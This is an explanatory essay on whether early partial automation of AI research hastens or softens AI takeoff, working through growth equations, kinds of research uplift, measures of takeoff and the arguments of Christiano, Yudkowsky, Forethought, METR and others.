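# Whether early partial automation of AI research hastens or softens AI takeoff

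## Partial automation, research uplift and the measures of takeoff

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of building better AI systems. They write most of the code at the companies that develop them, run many of the experiments and sometimes suggest what to try next. This stage, in which humans still do the remaining research tasks, is partial automation. Full automation begins when AI can do every AI research task at least as well as the humans it replaces. "AI research" in this debate covers all the work of developing better AI, from engineering and experiments to the choice of research directions. Takeoff is the passage from partly useful AI to AI far beyond human ability. The open question is whether partial automation makes takeoff gentler or makes it sooner and faster.

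Some writers think early partial automation of AI research softens takeoff. AI helps researchers make the easy improvements early, so fewer remain when full automation arrives and it makes less difference. Others think partial automation hastens takeoff because gains compound. AI that speeds up research leads sooner to AI that speeds it up more, so full automation arrives earlier than it would with human researchers alone. Still others doubt that early gains have much effect either way. They expect one-time gains, or gains limited by the tasks AI cannot yet do and the computing power that experiments need.

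The effect of early partial automation on takeoff determines how much time lies between the first visible warning and very capable AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that a very fast takeoff would leave society less time to steer away from dangers such as AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and less time to adapt to those it cannot avoid. Some defences are hard to speed up. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the uncertainty as an extreme planning problem for governments, since decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up research also makes the next one easier. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's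 own figure for the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Governments will prepare quite differently if they expect full automation ten months after that August figure rather than five years after it.

### What goes into AI progress

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by using what they have more cleverly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the language model GPT-3 as an example of the first, since it was basically a scaled-up GPT-2 yet could write working code and translate between languages. In this literature, software means everything other than hardware, including a model's architecture, training method and data, and the tools developers build around it. Software progress is the improvement that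 comes from better algorithms, data and methods with hardware held fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a developer with four times the chips and software three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. This formula is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, part of what looks like software progress depended on hardware growing at the same time and would slow if hardware stopped growing.

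Three inputs matter most for what follows:

- Research labour is the thinking and doing that goes into research. It used to come only from people and now comes partly from AI systems, which need computing power of their own to run.
- Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas.
- Training compute is the computing power that goes into the final model.

Labour and experiment compute together produce software progress, while training compute raises capabilities directly, without any new idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Because software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour, a large increase in labour need not bring an equally large increase in progress.

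### The law of motion for software

Most formal work on the question borrows an equation from the economics of innovation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research effort turns into new technology. Applied to AI software it reads:

rate of software change = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software efficiency. R is research effort per unit of time, combining labour and experiment compute. The constant a only sets the units.

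The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the loss from working in parallel, which arises because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by only about 1.41, and doubling the rate takes four times the effort.

The exponent β (beta) captures depletion: researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more effort. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, a × R^λ × S^(−β). If effort is constant and β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If β is 0.5, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. If β is zero, there is no depletion, and constant effort yields steady exponential growth.

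The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to software research. Forethought defines it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ratio fits this definition because, if research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles into growth at λ/β times that rate, which is the only rate at which rising effort and rising difficulty cancel out. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, software efficiency doubles once for every two doublings of research effort.

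Under full automation, this ratio also determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, or more able, so research effort rises in step with S. If R is proportional to S, as in Chan and colleagues' model, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). When λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes progress faster. This produces a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through software alone, with hardware held fixed. If r is below 1, progress slows from whatever pace it had reached at full automation. Published central estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, with wide error bands. The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort, because a study that includes growing hardware spending will find a higher r than AI labour alone could deliver.

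Partial automation changes how strongly R responds to S without changing the equation itself. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has perhaps the plainest version of this. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and suppose that AI does them so quickly that they never cause delays. Humans then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and research labour rises by a factor of 1/(1−f). At f = 0.5 the factor is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles research labour again, just as automating the first 50 percent did. In METR's model f itself rises with effective compute, so better software automates more tasks, which produces better software. Thomas Kwa, who developed the model, guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026.

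According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), two earlier forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, also use this kind of growth equation to convert research inputs into software efficiency. However, Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, which is slower than the growth a takeoff would bring. Taken literally, the models also imply that infinite labour yields infinite progress in finite time, which no real laboratory could achieve.

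### Four kinds of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies some quantity, and much confusion in the debate comes from not stating which quantity. Suppose AI triples the speed of half the work that researchers do and doesn't affect the rest. Six hours of work now takes four, one for the half that AI helps with and three for the rest, so research labour has risen by a factor of 1.5. If software progress depends on labour with an exponent of 0.5, and experiment compute has not changed, software progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growing hardware for the other half, total progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.11.

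| Kind of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed | given, on half the work | 3 |
| Research labour | 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) | 1.5 |
| Software progress | 1.5^0.5 | 1.22 |
| Total AI progress | 1/2 × 1.22 + 1/2 × 1 | 1.11 |

An engineer who reports coding three times as fast and a forecaster who estimates that AI progress is 11 percent faster may be describing the same laboratory. Each step from the first figure to the second rests on an assumption, and researchers disagree about all of them.

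Converting task speed into a labour gain of 1.5 assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they shift towards tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) separates the uplift on old tasks (the work people did before AI), the uplift on new tasks (the work they choose once they have it) and the uplift in the value of what they produce. If people allocate their time sensibly, the uplift in value lies between the other two. For example, if an engineer values documents and pieces of code according to the square root of their product, the uplift in the example above is 1.5 on old tasks, 1.73 in value and 2 on new tasks. The gap widens as AI gets faster, because people begin to do things they would never have bothered with before. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and a survey that asks how long this week's work would have taken without AI counts the full time they would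 have taken. The less one task can substitute for another, the closer the true gain stays to the uplift on old tasks, because slow tasks hold back the research as a whole. This is called task complementarity.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes two kinds of labour uplift. A serial uplift of X is equivalent to everyone working X times faster without AI, while a parallel uplift of X is equivalent to the company having X times as many people. Parallel uplift is much less useful for the same X, for the reasons λ represents. The share of work that AI does is a different quantity from either. Depending on how one counts, AI doing 90 percent of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial speed-up, since people may spend much of their time learning enough to tell the AI what to do.

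The step from labour to software progress matters most. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, so a fourfold serial uplift multiplies the rate of software progress by about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to software, so overall AI progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.75. The labour exponent is a judgement, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, the same fourfold uplift speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. METR (2026), in a separate note on researchers at Anthropic, guesses that overall research output would double at a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which implies almost the same exponent as Greenblatt's.

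Anthropic's estimate of this conversion is very different. Its staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from the model Claude Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. On Greenblatt's constants, a 5.3-fold uplift would be enough. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, apart from any disagreement about how large the uplift is. Part of the gap may come from the survey, if staff meant something looser than a serial speed-up, a possibility that Greenblatt allows for.

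In a more extreme case, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate in *Takeoff Forecast* that if AI sped up the coding part of research about a hundredfold, software progress would run only five times faster. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to supply research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Their "AI R&D progress multiplier" measures uplift in software progress, not in total progress or labour.

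The last step depends on how much of AI progress comes from software. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, puts the share at half, so making software progress 3.3 times faster makes total progress about 2.1 times faster. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that allow a rough check. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and estimates of software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Since growth rates add, software's share is a little over 40 percent on the low estimate and about 60 percent on the high one. Half and two thirds are therefore both defensible, though two thirds is a little high. All these calculations assume that hardware keeps growing at its old rate, however much AI speeds up research.

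### Five measures of takeoff

"Fast" and "slow" takeoff are as ambiguous as uplift. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, begins to distinguish their meanings. It describes AI progress as driven first by people, then by people and AI together, and finally almost entirely by AI. Suddenness is how many months or years the middle period lasts. Initial speed-up is how much faster progress is at the start of the AI-driven period than at the end of the human-driven one. The note also covers whether progress then accelerates, how fast it eventually becomes and where physical limits stop it.

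The suddenness of the transition and the initial speed-up can vary independently. Forethought thinks the transition could take anywhere from months to decades, and that progress at the end of it could be 2 or 100 times faster than before. The transition would not be instantaneous, because training a new leading model takes around three months, which delays each round of improvement, and because AI takes over varied tasks gradually. Forethought expects the transition to be more sudden for software than for chip design or manufacture, because software tasks are less varied, wholly digital and rich in data. The initial speed-up could also be largest for software. When Forethought wrote, a leading laboratory had a few hundred people doing software research, and automation could replace them with the equivalent of millions. Forethought cites estimates of 2 to 20 times the earlier pace for software,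 but calls them very speculative.

For the question of partial automation, five measures do most of the work.

| Measure | What it records | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of full automation | when AI can first do every AI research task | calendar date |
| Time from partial to full automation | the interval between a stated level of partial automation and full automation | months or years |
| Jump in pace at full automation | the pace of software progress just after full automation, divided by the pace just before | a factor |
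| Progress in the first year after | the gain in software efficiency over the following twelve months | orders of magnitude (factors of ten) |
| Peak pace | the fastest software progress ever reached | doublings per month |

The second measure is meaningful only once both ends of the interval are defined. Forethought starts the interval when adding 1 percent more AI workers raises the pace of progress a tenth as much as adding 1 percent more humans, and ends it when the ratio reaches nine tenths. It acknowledges that these points are arbitrary. At the end point, human labour still matters slightly more than AI labour, and full automation is some way off. Other authors use different end points. Forethought's "ASARA" (AI systems for AI R&D automation) corresponds to full automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "SAR" (superhuman AI researcher) is stricter because it requires AI to match the best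 human researcher while working 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers.

The size of the jump in pace depends on the baseline. Forethought's initial speed-up compares the pace of AI-driven progress with the pace at the end of human-driven progress, so it includes any acceleration during the transition. The jump at full automation is measured from the pace just before it, when AI was already doing much of the work. If partial automation had already brought software progress to four times the human pace and full automation brings it to ten times, the initial speed-up is 10 and the jump is 2.5, so people using different baselines can wrongly think they disagree.

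Peak pace also doesn't determine how much progress occurs in the first year. Forethought works through a case in which software takes one month to double when full automation arrives and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Progress is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, which many would call a fizzle, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

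"Hastens" is usually a claim about the date of full automation, and often also about the time from partial to full automation. "Softens" is usually a claim about the jump in pace, and sometimes about progress in the first year. The definitions allow both to be true of the same takeoff. Full automation could arrive years earlier than it would have without AI's help and still cause a smaller jump in pace when it arrives.

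## The case that early automation softens takeoff

The idea that early automation softens takeoff grew out of an older dispute over whether AI could suddenly begin to improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and so start an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast this as a question about returns, meaning how much more an AI can do after it spends effort on improving itself.

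Yudkowsky expressed the answer as a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor leads to. If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Easy improvements run out, and an amount of work w yields only log(w). Suppose w is 1,000. The first round yields 6.908 (using natural logarithms), reinvesting that raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, an AI as able as John von Neumann would do much less interesting work than he did, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

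If k is far above 1, the result is an explosion, which Yudkowsky thought likely. In the middle case, with k slightly above 1, he described a slow "combustion" in which the first AIs are expensive and do only a small part of the world's thinking. As they get cheaper, their share grows, and economic growth gradually speeds up from its human pace. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, and the case for a softer takeoff developed from it.

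### Mediocre self-improvement before excellent self-improvement

The best-known case for a gradual takeoff is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the AI itself, so somebody will build it first, and it will already change the world almost as much. By the same reasoning, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argued that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because the weaker systems matter too.

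Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they went far beyond chimpanzees after a fairly small change in the brain. Christiano replied that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. Investors reinforce this, because if a company could raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could profitably have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable one that would still transform it. A lab has the same reason to immediately start using an AI that does mediocre research instead of waiting for one that does good research.

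Yudkowsky replied to these arguments in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that mediocre self-improvement would come first but saw no reason why it should come years before the excellent kind, rather than a month or an hour. He gave the example of a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently with a neutron multiplication factor of 1.001 than with one of 0.999, though the design is almost identical. He also argued that, a year before Bitcoin, nobody had built a cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

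If every gain produces a further gain k times as large, an initial gain is multiplied by 1 + k + k² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−k) when k is below 1. The multiplier is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Strong amplification therefore begins before k reaches the threshold of 1, as Christiano's view requires, but most of it comes just below that threshold, as Yudkowsky's objection requires. How soft the approach feels depends on how long AI takes to cross that last stretch.

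The speed of takeoff also depends on how long each round of feedback takes. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The months needed to train a new model could slow AI progress in a similar way.

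Events since 2021 favour Christiano on the order and, so far, on the timing. AI has helped with AI research for far longer than an hour or a month without being able to take it over. But AI's share of the research at Anthropic rose so quickly during 2026 that this middle stage could still be short.

### Measuring the last step from the right place

Christiano's argument was about AI's effect on the whole economy, while the modern version is about research inside AI laboratories. Full automation would be an enormous gain for researchers with no AI, but six months before it arrives, a laboratory's researchers will already have AI that does most of the work, so the actual gain will be much smaller. The earlier AI will also have found many of the easy improvements, leaving harder problems for any extra research effort that full automation brings. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* reaches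 a similar conclusion, accepting that AI already makes research much easier but denying that this leads to a fast takeoff.

Estimates of the speed-up from full automation often use the wrong baseline for this purpose. Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that full automation would speed up progress even without a software intelligence explosion, and traces the gain to two causes. First, the supply of AI researchers rises with computing power, so it grows faster than the supply of human researchers. Second, the feedback from better software to better AI researchers multiplies the pace by 1/(1−r_cog), the same expression as before, where r_cog is the part of the returns to software research that comes through research labour.

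Davidson compares full automation with human researchers as they are today, but the feedback loop will be partly running well before full automation. Suppose r_cog is two thirds, so the complete loop triples the pace. If AI does enough of the research that labour responds to better software half as strongly as it would under full automation, the loop already multiplies the pace by 1.5. Completing it then doubles the pace instead of tripling it.

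The same issue affects forecasts of the first year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the initial speed-up from full automation at between 2 and 32 times. It gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress will happen in one year or less, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years will. The basic model goes straight from no acceleration to full automation, although a setting can phase the change in. A rough correction is to enter only the speed-up relative to the AI of eight months earlier. This gives around 2.5 years of progress in the first year, using one forecaster's guesses for the other inputs.

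That is a softer takeoff than ten years of progress in one year, but AI would still be advancing two and a half times as fast as before. The choice of eight months is also a judgement. Almost any steady acceleration looks gentle over a short enough interval, so a small improvement over last month's AI would be weak evidence of a soft takeoff. The interval has to be long enough for a laboratory or a government to act.

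Cost is another reason to expect a smaller jump. The first AI that can fully replace a researcher may well cost more than the researcher for the same amount of research. A laboratory that already divides its budget sensibly between salaries and computing power would gain little from being able to swap one for the other at market prices. But laboratories can't hire as many good researchers as they would like, and new staff take time to train, so even expensive AI researchers would help somewhat. The price of running AI at a given level of ability also tends to fall quickly, so high initial costs would probably delay the acceleration by months rather than prevent it.

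Reasoning models may show how easy gains can make progress look faster than its underlying rate. Before these models, developers trained language models mainly to predict text and made little use of the computing power available when a model answers a question. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, then taught models to reason at length before answering. Performance jumped, partly because nobody had seriously exploited this source of improvement before. A laboratory can make that change only once, so projecting the same jump every year would be a mistake.

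Yudkowsky gave a good reply to this kind of argument in 2013. He argued that every discovery is a one-time gain, but that this gives no reason to expect discoveries to stop at any particular point. AI's share of research grew rapidly in 2026, well after developers had adopted reasoning training, which suggests that reasoning training was not the last large gain available.

### Why a constant uplift fades

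The effect of depletion can be worked out from the law of motion. Suppose that research effort is already growing at a steady rate g, so that after t years it equals R₀ × e^(gt). AI then multiplies effort by a constant factor m. Because m is the same as e^(ln m), the new level of effort is

m × R₀ × e^(gt) = R₀ × e^(g × (t + ln(m)/g))

The right-hand side is the effort that the laboratory would have reached ln(m)/g years later without AI, so a constant uplift in research effort gives it a head start of that length. The parallel-work exponent λ does not change this figure, because it applies equally to the effort with AI and the later effort without it.

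If g is 0.86 a year, effort multiplies by about 2.4 annually, and a permanent doubling of effort gives a head start of about ten months. A permanent tenfold increase gives two years and eight months. The head start is shorter when effort is already growing faster, so if effort quadruples each year, a doubling gives only six months.

Software gains the lead gradually, because the existing improvements came from the smaller, unaided effort. The table shows the effect of doubling effort, with g at 0.86 and λ at 1, for a laboratory whose software was already growing at a steady rate.

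| Time since effort doubled | Pace of software progress, relative to no uplift | Lead gained so far |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.00 | none |
| 6 months | 1.48 | 4.2 months |
| 1 year | 1.27 | 6.4 months |
| 2 years | 1.10 | 8.4 months |
| 3 years | 1.04 | 9.1 months |

After three years the laboratory still has twice the research effort it would have had without AI, but its software is improving only 4 percent faster. The extra effort has gone into problems it would otherwise have reached later. In the long run software grows at λ/β times g, the same rate as without the uplift. If λ is below 1, the initial boost is smaller and fades more slowly, but the final lead is still ten months.

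This result requires depletion. If β were zero, doubling research effort (with λ at 1) would double the pace of software progress for good.

Earlier help from AI makes the jump at full automation smaller, as a comparison of two laboratories shows. Both automate fully on the same day, which raises their research effort to ten times what unaided humans would supply. The first had no earlier help from AI, while the second had twice the unaided level of effort throughout the previous two years. With g at 0.86 and both λ and β at 1, software progress speeds up tenfold in the first laboratory. In the second, research effort and the pace of progress both rise only fivefold that day, with the pace going from 1.1 to 5.5 times what it would have been without any AI.

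If the tenfold advantage over unaided humans stays fixed, software improves in the first year by a factor of 14.6 in the laboratory without early automation and 8.5 in the laboratory with it. Early automation has softened takeoff by two of the measures set out earlier, the jump in pace and progress in the first year after it.

### Where the argument is weakest

The largest assumption in this calculation is that the uplift stays constant. AI's contribution to research has been rising, and a rising uplift doesn't fade in the same way. If m grows at a steady rate h, research effort grows at g + h, so the long-run growth of software rises too. An uplift that doubles every year has an h of 0.69. With g at 0.86, that would make long-run software growth 80 percent faster. In METR's simple model, where humans do whatever AI can't, this would require the share of tasks left to humans to halve every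 year. The halving can't continue forever, but a few halvings would bring full automation close.

The argument also depends on early and later AI drawing on the same stock of improvements. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes self-improvement as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each category of work. Weak AI can help with the early categories, but the later ones need more intelligence. If the categories are largely separate, partial automation could use up the improvements a competent coding assistant can make without touching those that need a better researcher. Full automation would then arrive with plenty of easy gains still available. More computing power can also replenish the stock by allowing experiments that weren't feasible before.

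Even a small jump at full automation would not prove that takeoff had been gentle, because the sharpest acceleration, and most of the takeoff, might have come earlier if partly automated research had become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, so self-improvement may not require an AI as capable as a human computer scientist. A less capable one might make up for poorer ideas by trying many more of them, and could use each success in its next search. Yudkowsky also allowed that such an AI might instead be like an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running a compiler on its own code makes it faster once, but repeating the process achieves little.

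Easy improvements run out because somebody has made them, which also makes the software better. In the example above, the laboratory with early help from AI has a smaller jump and a slower first year, but its software is 1.8 times as efficient as the other's on the day of full automation and still about 6 percent ahead a year later. The example also assumes that both laboratories reach full automation on the same date, though the one with better software would probably get there first.

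## The case that early automation hastens takeoff

The case that partial automation hastens takeoff rests on a feedback loop. A laboratory whose AI helps with research develops better software than it otherwise would, and better software makes the next AI more helpful. The laboratory therefore reaches every later stage of automation earlier and spends less time in each.

Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *AIs accelerating AI research*, expected researchers to hand over whatever work they usefully could to each new generation of AI, so that each round would speed up the field more than the last. Language models were already writing code and fixing bugs, and one researcher Cotra knew put off coding work for the six hours that ChatGPT was down. Cotra thought it was too all-or-nothing to imagine, as an older picture did, that humans would do all the research until they built a superintelligence, which would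 then do all of it. Cotra left open how much of the acceleration would come before full automation rather than after.

Suppose full automation is five stages away and each stage would take humans without AI a year. After allowing for depletion, AI help raises the pace as follows.

| Stage | Pace with AI help | Time taken | Finished, with AI help | Finished, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1.0 years | 1 year |
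| 2 | 1.25 | 9.6 months | 1.8 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8 months | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 2 | 6 months | 3.0 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 3 | 4 months | 3.3 years | 5 years |

Full automation arrives after 3.3 years instead of five. The last two stages account for more than two thirds of the time saved, so the effect is easy to underestimate early on. A forecaster who measured the pace during stage 2 and projected it forward would expect full automation after 4.2 years, almost a year too late.

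Cotra advised forecasters who had pictured humans doing all the AI research to expect every milestone sooner, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but growing hardware resources and human research could have been enough without much help from automated research.

The writer Scott Alexander made a related point while discussing Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. In a sudden takeoff, AI improves at the pace of human research until a key discovery causes a jump in capability. In a gradual or "slow" takeoff, AI helps with the research from the start, so it is more capable at every date. Alexander wondered whether this depended on where one places the jump, and concluded that a world with early help from AI reaches it first wherever it is placed.

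That holds if both worlds have the same discoveries to make. If only one of them contains a cliff, its line could overtake the other's after the jump. The comparison therefore supports the claim that early help brings takeoff forward, but it doesn't show whether there is a cliff ahead.

### The feedback multiplier

The law of motion gives the strength of the loop, since in the long run software grows r times as fast as research effort. Suppose that people and hardware alone would make research effort grow at a rate g₀. AI labour adds to this as software improves. Let φ (phi) be AI labour's share of research output, in the sense that 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by φ percent. If AI labour rises in step with software efficiency, then the growth rate of software, g_S, satisfies

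g_S = r × (g₀ + φ × g_S)

which rearranges to

g_S = r × g₀ / (1 − φr)

Without the loop, software would grow at r × g₀, so the loop multiplies its long-run growth by 1/(1 − φr). The same formula applies to a chain reaction, with k in place of φr. Davidson's multiplier for full automation is the case in which AI supplies all the research labour.

| AI's share of research output (φ) | Multiplier if r = 0.7 | Multiplier if r = 1.2 |
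|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 2.4 | no finite value |
| 1 | 3.3 | no finite value |

If r is 1.2, the multiplier has no finite value once φ reaches 1/r, or about 0.83. Above that share, software progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips. A software intelligence explosion could therefore begin while research still needs humans.

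Progress can accelerate gradually even after crossing the threshold. If r is 1.2, φ is 0.9 and λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 4.5 percent less time than the one before, so it would take 15 doublings for the pace to double. Forethought illustrates an r above 1 with a similar loop in human history, in which more people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. World population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years to double again, and only 40 years to go from 3.2 to 6.4 billion.

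The multiplier also takes time to build up. Suppose a laboratory's research effort would grow at 0.86 a year without the loop, with r at 1.2 and λ at 1. If φ goes from zero to 0.5, software progress reaches 1.5 times its old pace after one year, 2.0 times after two and 2.2 times after three, approaching 2.5. A constant uplift instead gives its whole boost at once, and the boost then fades. If φ climbs to 1 within a year or two, the laboratory will reach full automation before most of the effect of partial automation has appeared.

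Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by multiplying three responses: how much software improvements raise AI capabilities, how much those capabilities raise research effort, and how much that effort improves software. Acceleration sustains itself when the product exceeds 1, whether or not AI does every task. They roughly calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports since the launch of coding agents suggest an increase of about 9 percent per point.

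Nine is three fifths of 15, so φr would be about 0.6 and the long-run multiplier about 2.5, a large effect for a loop that falls well short of sustaining itself. The estimate is fragile, because a figure of 12 percent instead of 9 would double the multiplier to 5. Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the return has been rising.

### What AI's share depends on

The share φ can be much smaller than the share of tasks that AI does. In the earlier example, AI triples the speed of half the work, and that half then takes a quarter of the total time. Making the AI 1 percent faster raises research labour by about a quarter of a percent, so φ is 0.25. If AI does that half nine times as fast, φ drops to 0.1, because little time remains to be saved. Treating φ as constant assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly well, so that a laboratory can keep benefiting from extra AI labour.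 If tasks substitute poorly, the loop weakens as AI gets faster.

AI can offset this by learning to do more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency (research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Both feed back into research. If each doubling of software efficiency lets AI take over a quarter of the tasks still left to humans, research labour rises by a third with every doubling in METR's simple model, where AI's tasks never cause delays. This has the same effect as a φ of 0.42, which at an r of 1.2 doubles the long-run growth of software. The whole gain comes from new tasks, because speeding up the old ones has no effect in that model.

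Experiment compute also limits φ. Greenblatt's exponents give labour 55 percent of the weight in software progress and experiment compute the rest. On those figures, φ could not exceed 0.55 even if AI did all the cognitive labour, so runaway growth would require an r above 1.8. An r slightly above 1 is therefore not enough for runaway growth before full automation unless labour matters much more than experiments, or better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

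The acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some parts of training much more than others. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them need a hundred times less, the total needed still falls by slightly less than half. The spurt ends unless AI starts improving the other process. A well-timed spurt could still be enough to bring full automation forward.

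Where the formula gives no finite value, real progress would still be finite. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, which lets them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, about the time it takes to train a leading model, every doubling from the fourth onwards takes three months and speed grows sixteenfold a year.

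Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time per round of improvement shrinks towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a bigger improvement than the last, and for concerns about takeoff, the difference between that and infinite growth matters little.

### Mathematics as a preview

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to accept the compounding argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thought automated research would then make so much progress in one year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly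 as early as 2027.

Part of his evidence came from inside the laboratories. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the Anthropic figure implies research work sped up by far more than double, because AI help doesn't by itself add chips or data. OpenAI's figure is weaker evidence because it measures spending rather than results. A single doubling of pace is consistent with both the early stage of a compounding process and a large one-time gain.

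Patel's more distinctive reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win Olympiad gold, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at posing new ones. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where the main aim is to learn whether a change improves models, not to develop theory for its own sake. He believes AI could make much progress there by searching persistently and combining known ideas. He reports a researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

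The analogy fits the kind of thinking involved better than it fits the work of checking the results. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, while a new training method may need a large experiment, and some methods that work in small models fail in big ones. An AI that produced a thousand promising ideas a day would still have to choose which few to test.

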